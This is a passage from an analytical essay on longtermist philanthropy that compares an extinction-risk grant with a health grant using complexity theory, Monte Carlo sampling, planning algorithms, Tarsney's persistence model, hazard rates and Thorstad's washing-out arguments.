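NP-hardness and undecidability describe the worst inputs, and the inputs people care about may be much easier. According to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve 3-SAT puzzles very efficiently in practice, though they still struggle with some practical cases. Stenseke adds that an NP-hard problem causes no trouble when the input is small, and that many such problems are hard only in one respect, which may be limited in a particular application. In belief networks, for example, inference is fast when the network is close to a simple tree, with few loops among its arrows. But Stenseke also says there is no guarantee that the real world fits the networks that are easy to compute.

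A commenter on Kinney's essay made what seems to me the most damaging objection to it.

Forecasters use models simple enough to compute, because otherwise they would get no probabilities. To estimate the chance that Belarus will have the same president in five years, a forecaster can start from how long similar rulers have lasted and adjust for what is special about this one. The predictions of such a tractable model may still be inaccurate, and complexity theory is little help in judging their accuracy.

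Kinney answers that a simple network with a node marked "AI catastrophe" is easy to draw, but that its simplicity doesn't justify relying heavily on the number it produces. He wants to see a model that is both demonstrably tractable and supported by data before anyone commits massive resources. This demand is sensible, but it concerns evidence and would be just as sensible if P equalled NP.

The theorems also aren't specific to the far future. Kinney recommends returning to causes like Peter Singer's drowning child, where we can see the danger and know we can help. But another commenter noted that if we can't compute the full consequences of reducing a distant risk, we can't compute those of saving the child either. Cooper's theorem doesn't refer to dates, and planning over a limited number of steps is already among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Kinney replied that we should be sceptical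 when an event is unprecedented and nobody has a well-developed model of what would cause it, and that this is more typical of long-term predictions. The LessWrong essay's author had no general answer to a similar objection but remained confident that distributing malaria nets is a good idea.

Both men are probably right to trust the nets, though not because of the theorems. People can count the health programme's first effect, and the funder may have no evidence about whether the programme's remote effects are good or bad on balance. The funder has no such countable effect to rely on when judging the risk programme.

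Another reply draws on the view, held by many longtermists, that the world is passing through a short unstable period and will then settle into a lasting condition, good or bad. One reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that planning for such a world is no harder than planning up to a fixed date. The author answered that an expected end is different from a fixed one. A snowstorm passes whatever we do, but the unstable period may end only when our own actions bring about a lasting condition, and we may not be able to tell which one we have reached. Stopping the model after ten years doesn't help, because the planner then has to put a value on the world as it stands in year ten, which brings back the problem she was trying to avoid. He accepted that deflecting an asteroid we have already found could be an easy case, since the date is fixed, we can see whether the asteroid has missed, and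 no opponent is working against us.

His answer allows for a middle case in which the planner can approximate the expected value. Suppose that in every decade, whatever anyone does, there is at least a 50% chance that the world settles, and that the planner can recognise and value the settled conditions. The chance that the world is still unsettled after 33 decades is then at most about one in 8.6 billion. With 10^13 lives at stake, ignoring what happens in a still-unsettled world after that point changes the expected value by fewer than 2,000 lives, the size of the health programme's benefit. If the chance of settling is only 5% per decade, the planner has to look 436 decades ahead to keep the error below 2,000 lives. In both cases she can reach any accuracy she chooses with a finite horizon, although the calculation may still be too long to carry out. She loses this guarantee if some policy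 could keep the world unsettled indefinitely, or if she could mistake a disastrous condition for a safe one.

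## Reducing the scenarios by grouping, sampling and limited search

People can often shorten a calculation that would take too long to finish by making it less accurate. Stenseke describes this as the usual trade-off with intractable problems, accepting a good enough answer instead of the best one. For the funder, an answer is good enough if its error is smaller than the difference in expected value between the two grants. At *p* = 0.51 the risk programme is ahead by 18,000 lives out of 10^13, or about two billionths of the value at stake. Few approximations can measure a difference that small unless their errors affect both grants equally and cancel.

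### Grouping scenarios into classes

The funder's formula already groups scenarios. It assigns a value of 10^13 lives to every future in which humanity survives the century and zero to every future in which humanity dies out. Each of these two groups is a *scenario class*, a set of scenarios that the modeller treats as one because they consider them about equally good.

Grouping scenarios does not change the expected value, provided the group's value is an average that weights each scenario by its probability. Suppose two scenarios have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 and are worth 200 and 600 lives. Separately, they add 20 + 180 = 200 lives to the expected value. Together they have a probability of 0.4 and an average value of 500, and 0.4 × 500 is also 200. The same is true of a group of any size, however much its members differ.

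Grouping causes errors when an option changes the relative probabilities of the scenarios inside a class. If a grant makes the two scenarios equally likely, at 0.2 each, they add only 160 lives. The class still has a probability of 0.4, so a model that keeps the old average of 500 gives 200, which is 40 too many. To compare two grants without this error, the modeller needs classes whose average value is the same under both, or a model that accounts for changes in the averages.

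Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from a research nonprofit, gives a formula that tracks the change. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a global tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the chances of avoiding one without an option and with it, and let *K*₀ and *K*₁ be the average values of the futures that avoid one. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the option changes the expected value by

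(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The term before the plus sign is the effect on the chance of survival, and the term after it is the effect on how good the surviving futures are. The funder's formula leaves out the second term.

Forethought imagines a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century but make civilisation 5% worse at all later times. If the average surviving future is worth 100 without this government, the government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95. A model that groups all surviving futures into a single class worth 100 would instead show a gain of 1.

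The funder's case is far more sensitive to small effects because the risk programme changes extinction risk so little. If the programme also made the average surviving future one part in 10 million worse, perhaps by concentrating power slightly, that would cancel its whole benefit. The health programme's 2,000 lives are only one part in 5 billion of the future at stake, so a tiny effect on later institutions could outweigh them too. The funder can leave such effects out if the evidence about them is symmetrical, but has to argue separately that it is.

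The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended treating survival as one class, at least as a rule of thumb. His rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2014) says in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* that the rule will not always give the right answer. It works best if almost all likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, and if people's actions can do little except move probability between these two groups. Forethought examines three reasons for expecting these conditions to hold and finds each of them weak.

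One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation may gradually improve until it is close to the best possible. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another argument is that value may have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. That limit would have to be well above the value of the present world but within easy reach of most futures. Forethought also doubts that badness has a limit, and without one, terrible futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

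The remaining reason is that the best use of resources may be so much better than almost any other that only futures devoted to it have much value. Forethought replies that groups with different aims may divide the resources. The future could then have any fraction of the best possible value, depending on how much the group pursuing the best use controls, and people today might influence that fraction. This reply seems strong, because groups could still divide the resources even if the best use were far better than the others.

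Even if futures split sharply into good and worthless ones, the funder could not ignore differences among the surviving futures. If these differed in value by only 1%, a grant that moved their average by a hundred-thousandth of that range would matter as much as the entire shift in extinction risk.

Grouping can also fail when a model covers many time periods. Suppose half of all peaceful worlds face a 1% risk of extinction per decade and the other half face 20%, and a modeller merges them into one class with the average risk of 10.5%. After 30 decades, the merged model gives a 3.6% chance of survival. The correct figure is 37%, because the high-risk worlds die out early and most of the survivors are low-risk. Merging is certain to be harmless at every step only if the merged states have the same chance of moving into each of the other classes.

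The modeller can test a grouping by splitting a large class and repeating the calculation. If the ranking of the grants changes, the class was too coarse. If the ranking stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the grouping is adequate, because the split may have missed the difference that matters, and no split can separate outcomes that nobody has thought of.

### Sampling scenarios at random

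The Monte Carlo method replaces the full list of scenarios with a random sample. A computer runs the model many times, choosing each development with the probability the model assigns to it. The average value of the resulting histories estimates the expected value.

Suppose the value of a single run has variance σ², the average squared distance from its mean. The variances of independent runs add, so the sum of *N* runs has variance *N*σ². Dividing the sum by *N* to get the average divides the variance by *N*², which leaves σ²/*N*. The square root of this, σ/√*N*, is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the model's true expected value, and it does not depend directly on the number of possible scenarios.

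In the earlier example of 100 steps up, down or level, the expected total is 10 and the standard deviation σ is about 8.3. A sample of 10,000 runs covers almost none of the paths, but it estimates the expected total with a standard error of 0.083. With 1,000 steps there are about 10^477 paths and the expected total is 100, but the standard error for 10,000 runs rises only to 0.26. The standard error depends on the variance of the total and the number of runs, not directly on the number of paths, as Shapiro (2003) also explains in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*.

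Estimating the probability of a rare event takes many runs because the event occurs in so few of them. If the event has probability *q* and each run is scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which is very close to *q* when *q* is small. After *N* runs, the standard error as a fraction of *q* is therefore about 1/√(*qN*), or one over the square root of the expected number of occurrences. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 occurrences. For an event with a probability of one in 10 million, that requires a billion runs, and the estimate will still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time.

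A sample that is too small may show no sign of the problem. A million runs will probably miss a one-in-10-million event. The same can happen in the earlier example, where a 1% credence in a vastly larger future raised the expected number of lives about 100-fold from 10^14. With 50 runs, there is a 61% chance that every run gives 10^14. The estimate is then about 100 times too low, but the standard error calculated from the sample is zero because the results are identical.

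The funder must also detect a small change in a larger risk, which is harder than estimating one rare event. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 10% without the grant, and the grant lowers it by one in 10 million. The variance per run is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With *N* independent runs for each option, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.18/*N*). *N* must be about 7 × 10^13 for the change in risk to equal 1.96 standard errors, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. With that many runs, the result would pass the threshold only half the time, and passing it 80% of the time takes twice as many.

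A computer that completed a billion runs a second would finish 7 × 10^13 runs in about 19 hours, so this is feasible for a very simple model. If each run took a second, each option would need about 2.2 million years of computing.

#### Getting more from each run

*Importance sampling* makes rare events more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. *Further Variance Reduction Methods*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, recommends it for events that are rare but have a large impact. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if seven independent safeguards all fail, each with probability 0.1, so its probability is one in 10 million. The modeller can instead simulate each safeguard as failing half the time, so that all seven fail in about one run out of 128. She then counts each such run as (0.1/0.5)^7, or 0.0000128, of a catastrophe. The expected average is still one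 in 10 million, but about 12,700 runs give the same accuracy as a billion runs of ordinary simulation.

This works well only if the modeller knows how the catastrophe comes about. Suppose a second catastrophe, just as likely as the first, can happen only when all seven safeguards hold, perhaps because everyone has become complacent. Safeguards rarely all hold in the altered simulation, so this catastrophe would appear about once in 600 million runs, and her 12,700 runs would almost certainly miss it. She would put the total risk at half its true level and believe her estimate was within about 10%. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, a textbook chapter, describes adaptive methods that search for the important scenarios numerically when nobody knows a good way to alter the probabilities, but these methods still search only the scenarios the model includes.

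At a 10% risk, extinction is not rare, so making it more common in the simulation would do little to help detect the grant's effect. *Shared random numbers* can help much more. The modeller simulates each history twice, with and without the grant, using the same random draws for the weather, elections and accidents. Shapiro explains that the variance of the difference between the paired outcomes is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how closely they move together. In the ideal case, the grant changes the outcome in only one pair in 10 million, and about 4 × 10^7 pairs are enough to reach the same threshold. This is a bare minimum, because only about four of those pairs would have different outcomes.

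The grant may also do harm, which makes the net shift smaller and harder to detect. In the model behind the table, the grant works as intended in each run with probability *p* and backfires with probability 1 − *p*.

| Probability *p* that the risk programme helps | Net reduction in extinction risk | Independent runs for each option | Ideally paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 7 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^7 pairs |
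| 0.51 | 1 in 500 million | 1.7 × 10^17 | 10^11 pairs |
| 0.501 | 1 in 5 billion | 1.7 × 10^19 | 10^13 pairs |

At the break-even point of *p* = 0.501, the computer that completes a billion runs a second would need about 550 years for each option if the runs were independent, but less than six hours if they were ideally paired.

Ideal pairing is hard in a detailed simulation of the world because, as in Lenman's bandit story, the two histories soon contain different people. The shared random numbers then no longer correspond to the same events. Once the two outcomes are unrelated, 18% of the pairs differ, half in each direction, and pairing has no advantage. A coarser model without individual births can preserve the pairing, but the modeller has to assume that the omitted changes make no difference on average.

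None of these techniques can correct a wrong model. Shapiro assumes that the modeller already knows the probabilities. More runs bring the estimate closer to the model's expected value, and importance sampling and shared random numbers speed this up, but the model's expected value may be far from the truth. If the modeller enters *p* = 0.51, even 10^17 runs will only give 0.51 back, though the grant may be more likely to harm than to help. The modeller can discover the error only by comparing the model with real events or with another model. If two reasonable models disagree by much more than their standard errors, further runs of either will not show which is right. This problem is separate from Kinney's objection that sampling can become slow once a model has to take observations into account.

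### Searching a limited number of steps ahead

So far the simulated people have followed some fixed policy. If the modeller wants them to choose well, she can't just generate complete histories and find the best decisions for each one. Suppose a government has to stockpile one of two vaccines before one of two equally likely viruses appears. A modeller who can see the whole history would pick the right vaccine every time, but the real government has to choose without knowing which virus will appear and will be right half the time. Shapiro shows that sampling complete histories solves an easier problem, in which everyone knows the future after the first decision, and so makes the options look better than they are.

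The planner can avoid this by sampling several continuations from each situation and choosing one action for all of them. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, study a way to do this when the planner can see the state of the world. She needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. From the current state, she tries each of *k* actions *C* times, then does the same from every resulting state, and so on for *H* steps. She gives the final states a value of zero and works backwards. At each earlier state, she estimates each action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the *C* states that followed it, and takes the highest estimate as the state's value.

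Searching *H* steps ahead takes about (*kC*)^*H* simulator calls, where *k* is the number of actions and *C* is the number of samples of each. This number doesn't depend on how many states the world has, because a small sample can give a good estimate of an average even if it misses nearly all the possible next states. But it grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and ten samples of each, searching three steps ahead takes about 8,000 calls, ten steps take about 10^13 and 100 steps take about 10^130.

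Ten samples are also far too few for the guarantee that Kearns and colleagues prove. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, their formulas require about 55 billion samples of each action and 79 steps, or roughly 10^872 calls. Among other changes, Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper steps, which reduces the running time to about its square root. Merging identical states at the same step can reduce the work much more. If the planner can reach only 1,000 different states, a search of 100 steps has at most 100,000 entries.

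Without some such structure, no method can avoid exponential growth. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a branching tree in which the planner goes left or right at each of *H* steps and only one of the 2^*H* end points, chosen at random, has a reward. Any method that uses only the simulator needs on the order of 2^*H* calls to find the reward, or about 10^30 for 100 steps. Nothing random happens after the start, so the difficulty comes entirely from having no clues along the way about which branches are promising.

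#### Results from stochastic programming

Engineers and economists meet the same problem in multistage stochastic programming, a branch of optimisation that plans a series of decisions as new information arrives. Shapiro (2019), in *Computational complexity of stochastic programs*, estimates that the number of scenarios a planner needs to sample grows like ε^(−2(*T* − 1)), where *T* is the number of stages and ε is the permitted error. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 scenarios for two stages, 100 million for three and 10^36 for ten. The number multiplies because every sampled situation needs its own sample of what could follow. Lan (2019), in *Complexity of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming*, cites work by Arkadi Nemirovski and Shapiro for the result that exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

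Lan shows that some long problems are much easier to solve. If the random events at different stages are independent, each stage has few decision variables, and the costs are convex, then with discounting, at least some methods need a number of iterations that grows only linearly with the number of stages. Convexity roughly means that a blend of two plans never costs more than the same weighted average of their costs.

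Brazil's electricity planners solve a problem with 120 monthly stages to decide how much water to keep in the country's reservoirs and how much to use for power now. A few reservoir levels summarise most of what matters about the past. The method produces a plan and a lower limit on what the best plan could cost. Planners can use the gap between their plan's cost and this limit to tell when the approximation is poor. Shapiro reports that the gap rose from 4% to 20% when a more realistic model of water inflows increased the number of state variables from four to eight.

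*Sample Complexity of Data-driven Multistage Stochastic Programming under Markovian Uncertainty* (2024) gives a similarly encouraging result when each stage's random events depend only on those of the stage before. The data needed then grows as a power of the number of stages, even if the planner has to estimate the probabilities from the data. A hydropower planner can use many years of rainfall records, but the funder has only one unfinished record of human history, and nobody knows which few quantities would summarise it.

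The planner can also consider fewer policies. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, show that a finite amount of simulated data can be enough to choose well from a restricted class of policies, even when the world is infinitely large and only partly visible. A bound in Shapiro's 2003 paper suggests that, for a given accuracy and variance, the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of options. At 95% confidence, 1,000 fixed policies would therefore need less than three times as many random histories as two. The planner still has to evaluate every policy on each history.

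The logarithm helps much less if she considers every possible policy, because it is then proportional to the number of decision points, which roughly triples with each step in the funder's ten-step example. A restricted list of policies avoids this growth, but the best policy on the list may be much worse than the best one available.

### Scoring the position reached

Chess programs face a similarly large tree of possibilities and still play far better than people. A classic program looks some number of moves ahead, including the opponent's replies, and scores each position it reaches. Bostrom describes a typical score as a weighted sum of the pieces' value and mobility, the king's safety and control of the centre. The program then works backwards from the scores to choose a move. Kearns and colleagues point out that a planner using sparse sampling can do the same by replacing the zeros at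 the end of the search with estimates of each final state's value.

Go has many more possible moves at each turn than chess, and for a long time nobody could write a good formula for scoring its positions. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network that had learned to predict the winner from a position by training on games the program had played against itself. A second network suggested which moves were worth examining.

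A program can learn such a score because the rules are fixed, every game ends with a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games. Programmers can also check the score. Of 10,000 positions that the program rates as 70% likely to win, about 7,000 should end in victory. When the program makes a mistake, it can search again on the next move, and a lost game wastes only computing time.

The funder would need a comparable score for the state of civilisation at the end of the search. Setting that score to zero can lead to absurd advice. A hydropower planner who assigned no value to the water left after the last month would run the reservoirs dry. Brazil's planners add five extra years to their five-year plan to reduce this effect. Similarly, if a model of humanity stopped in 2100 and assigned no value to anything afterwards, its highest-scoring plan would use up whatever people might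 need in 2101.

Survival is the simplest candidate for a score. It is easy to define, and because extinction is permanent, whether people survive one period has implications for all later ones. But like the broad class discussed above, it doesn't distinguish a flourishing society from a miserable one. A count of the options still open would distinguish more states. Keeping options open can also serve as a decision rule, but using it as a score requires some judgement about which options are worth having. For example, a new way to make deadly viruses gives people more options, but few people would consider it an improvement.

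Bostrom suggests wisdom, international cooperation and the order in which technologies arrive as components of a score. He looks for "signposts", quantities that meet two conditions: we can tell whether an action increases them, and we have good reason to think that an increase is good or bad. "Expected value" fails the first condition, because working out which actions increase it is the problem we started with. The number of people in a room is easy to measure but can fail the second, because we may not know whether we want more of them.

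Many familiar measures fail the second condition. Bostrom finds it very hard to say whether faster economic growth is good for the long-term future. In his example, a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list. The department runs a little better, but the main long-term effect may be to speed up AI slightly, which he thought in 2014 would probably be bad. In chess, by contrast, the programmers could settle an argument about the value of a knight by having the program play another million games.

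One test of a score doesn't require waiting for the final outcome. If the score is the chance that humanity survives to some fixed date, today's score must equal the average of the scores it could have ten years from now, weighted by probability and counting extinction as zero. For example, a score of 90% today might lead to 95% or 85% with equal probability, but it can't lead to 95% in every case. Scores that tend to drift in a direction people could have predicted are flawed. Passing this test doesn't show that a score is accurate, since a score that stayed at 90% whatever happened would pass for as long as humanity survived.

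A useful score must also predict outcomes. Researchers could calculate it for past societies, using only what people knew at the time, and check whether those with high scores more often avoided civil war, famine and collapse. They could not test whether it predicts human extinction, because humanity has survived throughout the historical record.

The number of cases also limits the accuracy of such a test. Researchers would need about 2,500 independent cases to check, with a standard error of one percentage point, whether societies with a score of 50% do well half the time. Some 200 countries over seven decades provide only 1,400 ten-year periods, and neighbouring countries and successive decades are far from independent. History might support a broad judgement, such as that cooperation between great powers lowers the risk of disaster, but it could not confirm a change in probability of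 one in 10 million.

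## Deciding how far ahead to count effects

Scoring the world at the end of a search would matter much less if a grant's effects had faded by then. The funder could compare the two grants up to the year 2200, say, and treat everything later as equally good. The *washing out* hypothesis would justify this. Under this hypothesis, a present choice makes less difference to expected value the further ahead we look. Tarsney quotes an early version from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* of 1903. Moore thought that nobody who weighs effects rationally relies on forecasts more than a few centuries ahead, and that people are usually satisfied with a balance of good within a few years, months or days.

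Some effects don't matter in the long run because they end. A flood destroys a bridge, the town builds another, and fifty years later the traffic is what it would have been anyway. Other effects last, but nobody can tell whether they are good or bad, so the possible gains and losses cancel in the expected value. Longtermists reply that some effects last because they put the world in a state that persists. Extinction, for example, is permanent, and most people are fairly confident that it would be bad. Tarsney's model shows how long a state has to persist for this reply to succeed.

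### A model of lasting differences

The model covers attempts to put the world into a better state that then lasts. The better state must be much better, the action must make it noticeably more likely, and the state must persist once reached. The worse state must also be one that would have persisted without the action. If a campaign abolishes a cruel practice that the country would have abolished 30 years later anyway, the campaign's benefit lasts 30 years, even if the abolition is permanent.

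Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One is a public health grant that saves about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is a grant meant to reduce the risk of extinction. He treats the far future as starting 1,000 years from now and uses *d* for how much the second grant raises the chance that humanity survives until then.

After that date, two kinds of event can cancel the grant's effect. A catastrophe can destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save, or a new civilisation can replace humanity if it has died out, perhaps because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere. In both cases it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years. If cancelling events occur at a constant expected rate of *r* per year, the probability that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*). If *r* is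 0.001, this probability is 90% after a century and 37% after a millennium.

The grant's expected value is *d* multiplied by the sum, over all later years, of the value of civilisation in that year times e^(−*rt*). In the *steady-state* version, humanity stays in the Solar System and civilisation is worth a constant amount *v* each year. The sum is then

∫ *v* e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *v*/*r*.

The first cancelling event happens after 1/*r* years on average, so the total is the yearly value times the average number of years the difference lasts. If the rate is ten times higher, the total is ten times smaller.

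In the *cubic-growth* version, humanity spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. The volume it occupies, and roughly the number of stars it can use, grows with the cube of time. If value grows as *t*³, the sum is proportional to

∫ *t*³ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = (3/*r*) × (2/*r*) × (1/*r*) × (1/*r*) = 6/*r*⁴.

Each factor comes from one step of integration by parts, which lowers the power of *t* by one and divides by *r*. The result is 6 × 10^12 at 0.1% a year and 6 × 10^8 at 1%. Raising the rate tenfold divides the total by 10,000 because most of the value comes late, and a higher rate removes almost all of the value in those years.

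Tarsney chooses most of his numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if humanity spent 1,000 years devoting all its labour to survival, it would raise its chances of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *d* is 2 × 10^−14. The funder's risk programme, if it is certain to help, does 500,000 times better per dollar. He also assumes that Earth supports 6 billion healthy lives at a time, that each settled star supports 300 million, and that settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light.

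| Cancelling events per year | Extinction grant's value, as a multiple of the health grant's: steady state | The same, with cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million |

With cubic growth, the extinction grant has the higher expected value if cancelling events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. The ten-thousandfold rule holds closely for annual rates between 0.1% and 0.001%. It fails at 1%, where nearly all the value comes from Earth, and at 0.0001%, where humanity has time to fill the Milky Way and spread into much emptier space. In the steady state, the grant has the higher expected value only if cancelling events happen less than once in 83 million years, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. But this threshold depends heavily on *d*.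 If a million dollars raised the chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and the Solar System eventually held 100 times as much value as Earth does now, the grant would have the higher expected value at rates of up to 0.6% a year.

Nobody knows which version is right, or what *r* is, so Tarsney also averages over the possibilities. He gives the cubic version a probability of one in a thousand. Within that version, he gives a probability of one in a thousand to a rate of at most one event per million years, and he puts the rest on the steady state at 0.1% a year. The extinction grant is then worth 47 times as much as the health grant. Nearly all of this value comes from the cubic version with the low rate, which has a probability of one in a million and makes the extinction grant worth 47 million times as much as the health grant. The extinction grant has only a 2 × 10^−14 probability of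 making a difference, so the chance that it saves humanity and that this scenario is the true one is about 2 × 10^−20.

In a more exotic future, computers built around each star could run the equivalent of 10^25 happy human lives at a time. Within the cubic version, giving this future a one-in-a-million chance is enough on its own to make the extinction grant's expected value about 1,000 times the health grant's. One reviewer thought the right probability might be as low as 10^−1000, which would make the contribution negligible. Tarsney finds that overconfident but admits such judgements are partly subjective. He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for someone who maximises expected value whatever the probabilities, but may fail for someone who refuses to base decisions on such tiny probabilities. If *d* is a more optimistic one in 10 million, and large, stable futures are more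 likely than not, that person might have to ignore probabilities as high as one in 100 million to prefer the health grant.

### What a constant hazard does to the horizon

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If an event that would cancel the effect has a constant hazard rate *r*, and the effect's yearly value is steady until then, the share of total expected value that lies beyond year *T* is e^(−*rT*). At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, 37% of the value lies beyond year 1,000 and 1% beyond year 4,600. A planner who can tolerate a 1% error can stop counting at year 4,600, which also avoids the theorems about endless horizons. If yearly value instead grows with the cube of time and the hazard rate is unchanged, 98% of the value lies beyond year 1,000, and the planner has to count about 10,000 years ahead for the same accuracy.

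This kind of cut-off gives later people's welfare full weight and multiplies it by the probability that the choice still affects them.

The funder's figure of 10^13 future lives implicitly assumes a hazard of 0.001% a year, or about 0.1% a century. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years, 100 million lives begin each year, so 10^13 lives take 100,000 years, which is the average duration at that hazard. A higher hazard would mean fewer future lives and change the comparison with the health programme's 2,000 lives.

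| Yearly hazard after this century | Expected future lives | Lives the risk programme saves if certain to help | Probability *p* of helping at which the grants break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10^13 | 1,000,000 | 0.501 |
| 0.01% | 10^12 | 100,000 | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 10^11 | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 10^10 | 1,000 | none |

Adding the 8 billion people now alive raises the 1,000 lives in the last row to 1,800, which is still below 2,000.

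People very worried about extinction may therefore have less reason to fund the risk programme than they expect, because preventing one catastrophe is worth less when another is likely to follow soon. A 10% risk in every century is about 0.1% a year, so *p* has to reach 0.6 for the risk programme to be the better choice. Martin Rees put the chance that humanity would not survive the present century at one half. If that risk continued, the yearly hazard would be about 0.7%, and the health programme would be the better choice at any *p* if the funder counted only future lives.

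The usual answer is that we live in a "time of perils", after which the danger will fall. If the hazard drops to 0.001% a year after this century, the table's first row applies to the funder again, however dangerous this century is. Tarsney regards the idea as plausible but speculative. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but much less against engineered diseases or hostile artificial intelligence. Most of the risks that worry people today were unimaginable a century ago, so new technologies may bring new ones.

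Uncertainty about the hazard also weakens the case for a cut-off. Suppose the funder assigns a 90% probability to a hazard of 0.1% a year and 10% to a hazard of 0.001%. The expected duration is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,900 years, and 88% of the value now lies beyond year 4,600, compared with 1% in the first calculation. If civilisation is still there after thousands of years, the hazard was probably the low one. The safety of a cut-off therefore depends on how confident the planner is that the hazard isn't much lower than she thinks.

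### How often effects persist

Extinction is an unusual case, and the model has little bearing on ordinary decisions. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that far-future effects may decide some choices but argues that they decide far fewer than many longtermists suppose. He looks for choices in which the best option overall is also nearly the best for the far future, and its expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of any alternative.

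He thinks that for most actions, the probability of large long-term effects falls faster than their size grows. If an action's long-term effect follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of a benefit above 50 lives is less than one in a million. Astronomical benefits are possible but add almost nothing to the expected value.

Some of Thorstad's evidence comes from economists who study the lasting effects of historical events. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Other studies report lasting effects, such as lower trust in the parts of Africa most affected by the slave trade, and a sharper division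 of labour between men and women where farmers adopted the plough. Thorstad notes that critics dispute many of these findings, and that most of the events also had enormous short-term effects.

This evidence doesn't rule out *path-dependence*, in which early events decide which of several lasting conditions a society ends up in. A bombed city can recover because its harbour and railway lines still make it a good place to live, but a constitution or a moral code may have no natural level to return to. Economic recovery after bombing is therefore weak evidence about political institutions, and the studies of trust and the plough suggest that some social effects do last for centuries. Some institutions and values may be easy to change for a while and then very hard to change, so someone who identified them could make a lasting difference. Tarsney notes that a sceptic could accept this and still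 object that we understand societies too poorly to identify them. He thinks changes to institutions or values are probably easier to undo than extinction.

When effects do last, forecasting errors can still wash them out. Thorstad borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before seeing any forecast, the funder thinks a grant's long-term value is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a variance of σ²_U. The forecast equals the true value plus a random error with variance σ²_ε. The best estimate is then the forecast multiplied by

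*D* = 1/(1 + σ²_ε/σ²_U).

At *p* = 0.51, the funder's estimate for the risk programme is 20,000 lives. If the standard deviation is 1,000 lives for the grant's value and 10,000 for the error in the estimate, *D* is 1/101 and the estimate shrinks to about 200 lives, well below the health programme. If both are 10,000, the estimate shrinks to 10,000 lives, still above the health programme. The choice between programmes therefore depends on how large an effect the funder thought possible beforehand, and a bell curve may be the wrong way to represent those expectations for a grant meant to prevent extinction.

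Thorstad also points out that people can only choose among options they have thought of. Saving the sight of 17 particular children on the right days might change the course of history for the better. But a donor with $5,000 doesn't know who those children are, so she chooses among half a dozen charities that treat blindness.

Thorstad's example of a choice that may pass all these tests is the Space Guard Survey, an American search for dangerous asteroids. It cost 70 million dollars and has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. Astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, past impacts provide evidence about the damage, and extinction is permanent. He supposes that an asteroid of this size hits about once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that 10^13 future lives are at stake. From these assumptions,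 he calculates that the survey cost about 7 dollars per expected life saved.

That figure seems to leave out the chance of an impact. Multiplying all three numbers gives about 1,700 lives, at $42,000 each, roughly ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets. With 10^14 future lives, the survey costs about the same per life as bednets. It is clearly cheaper only with a larger future, even assuming that detection always prevents extinction. So even this favourable case depends on how long the future is likely to last.

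Thorstad is more doubtful about engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, where there is less evidence and spending can backfire. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, put at least 30 million dollars into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. He suggests that they may instead have helped fund a company that will build dangerous systems.

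### The record of long-range forecasts

Evidence can partly settle how far ahead people can forecast, but little of it covers more than a few years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely particular countries were to openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change, through secession or otherwise. Some of them had specialised in these subjects.

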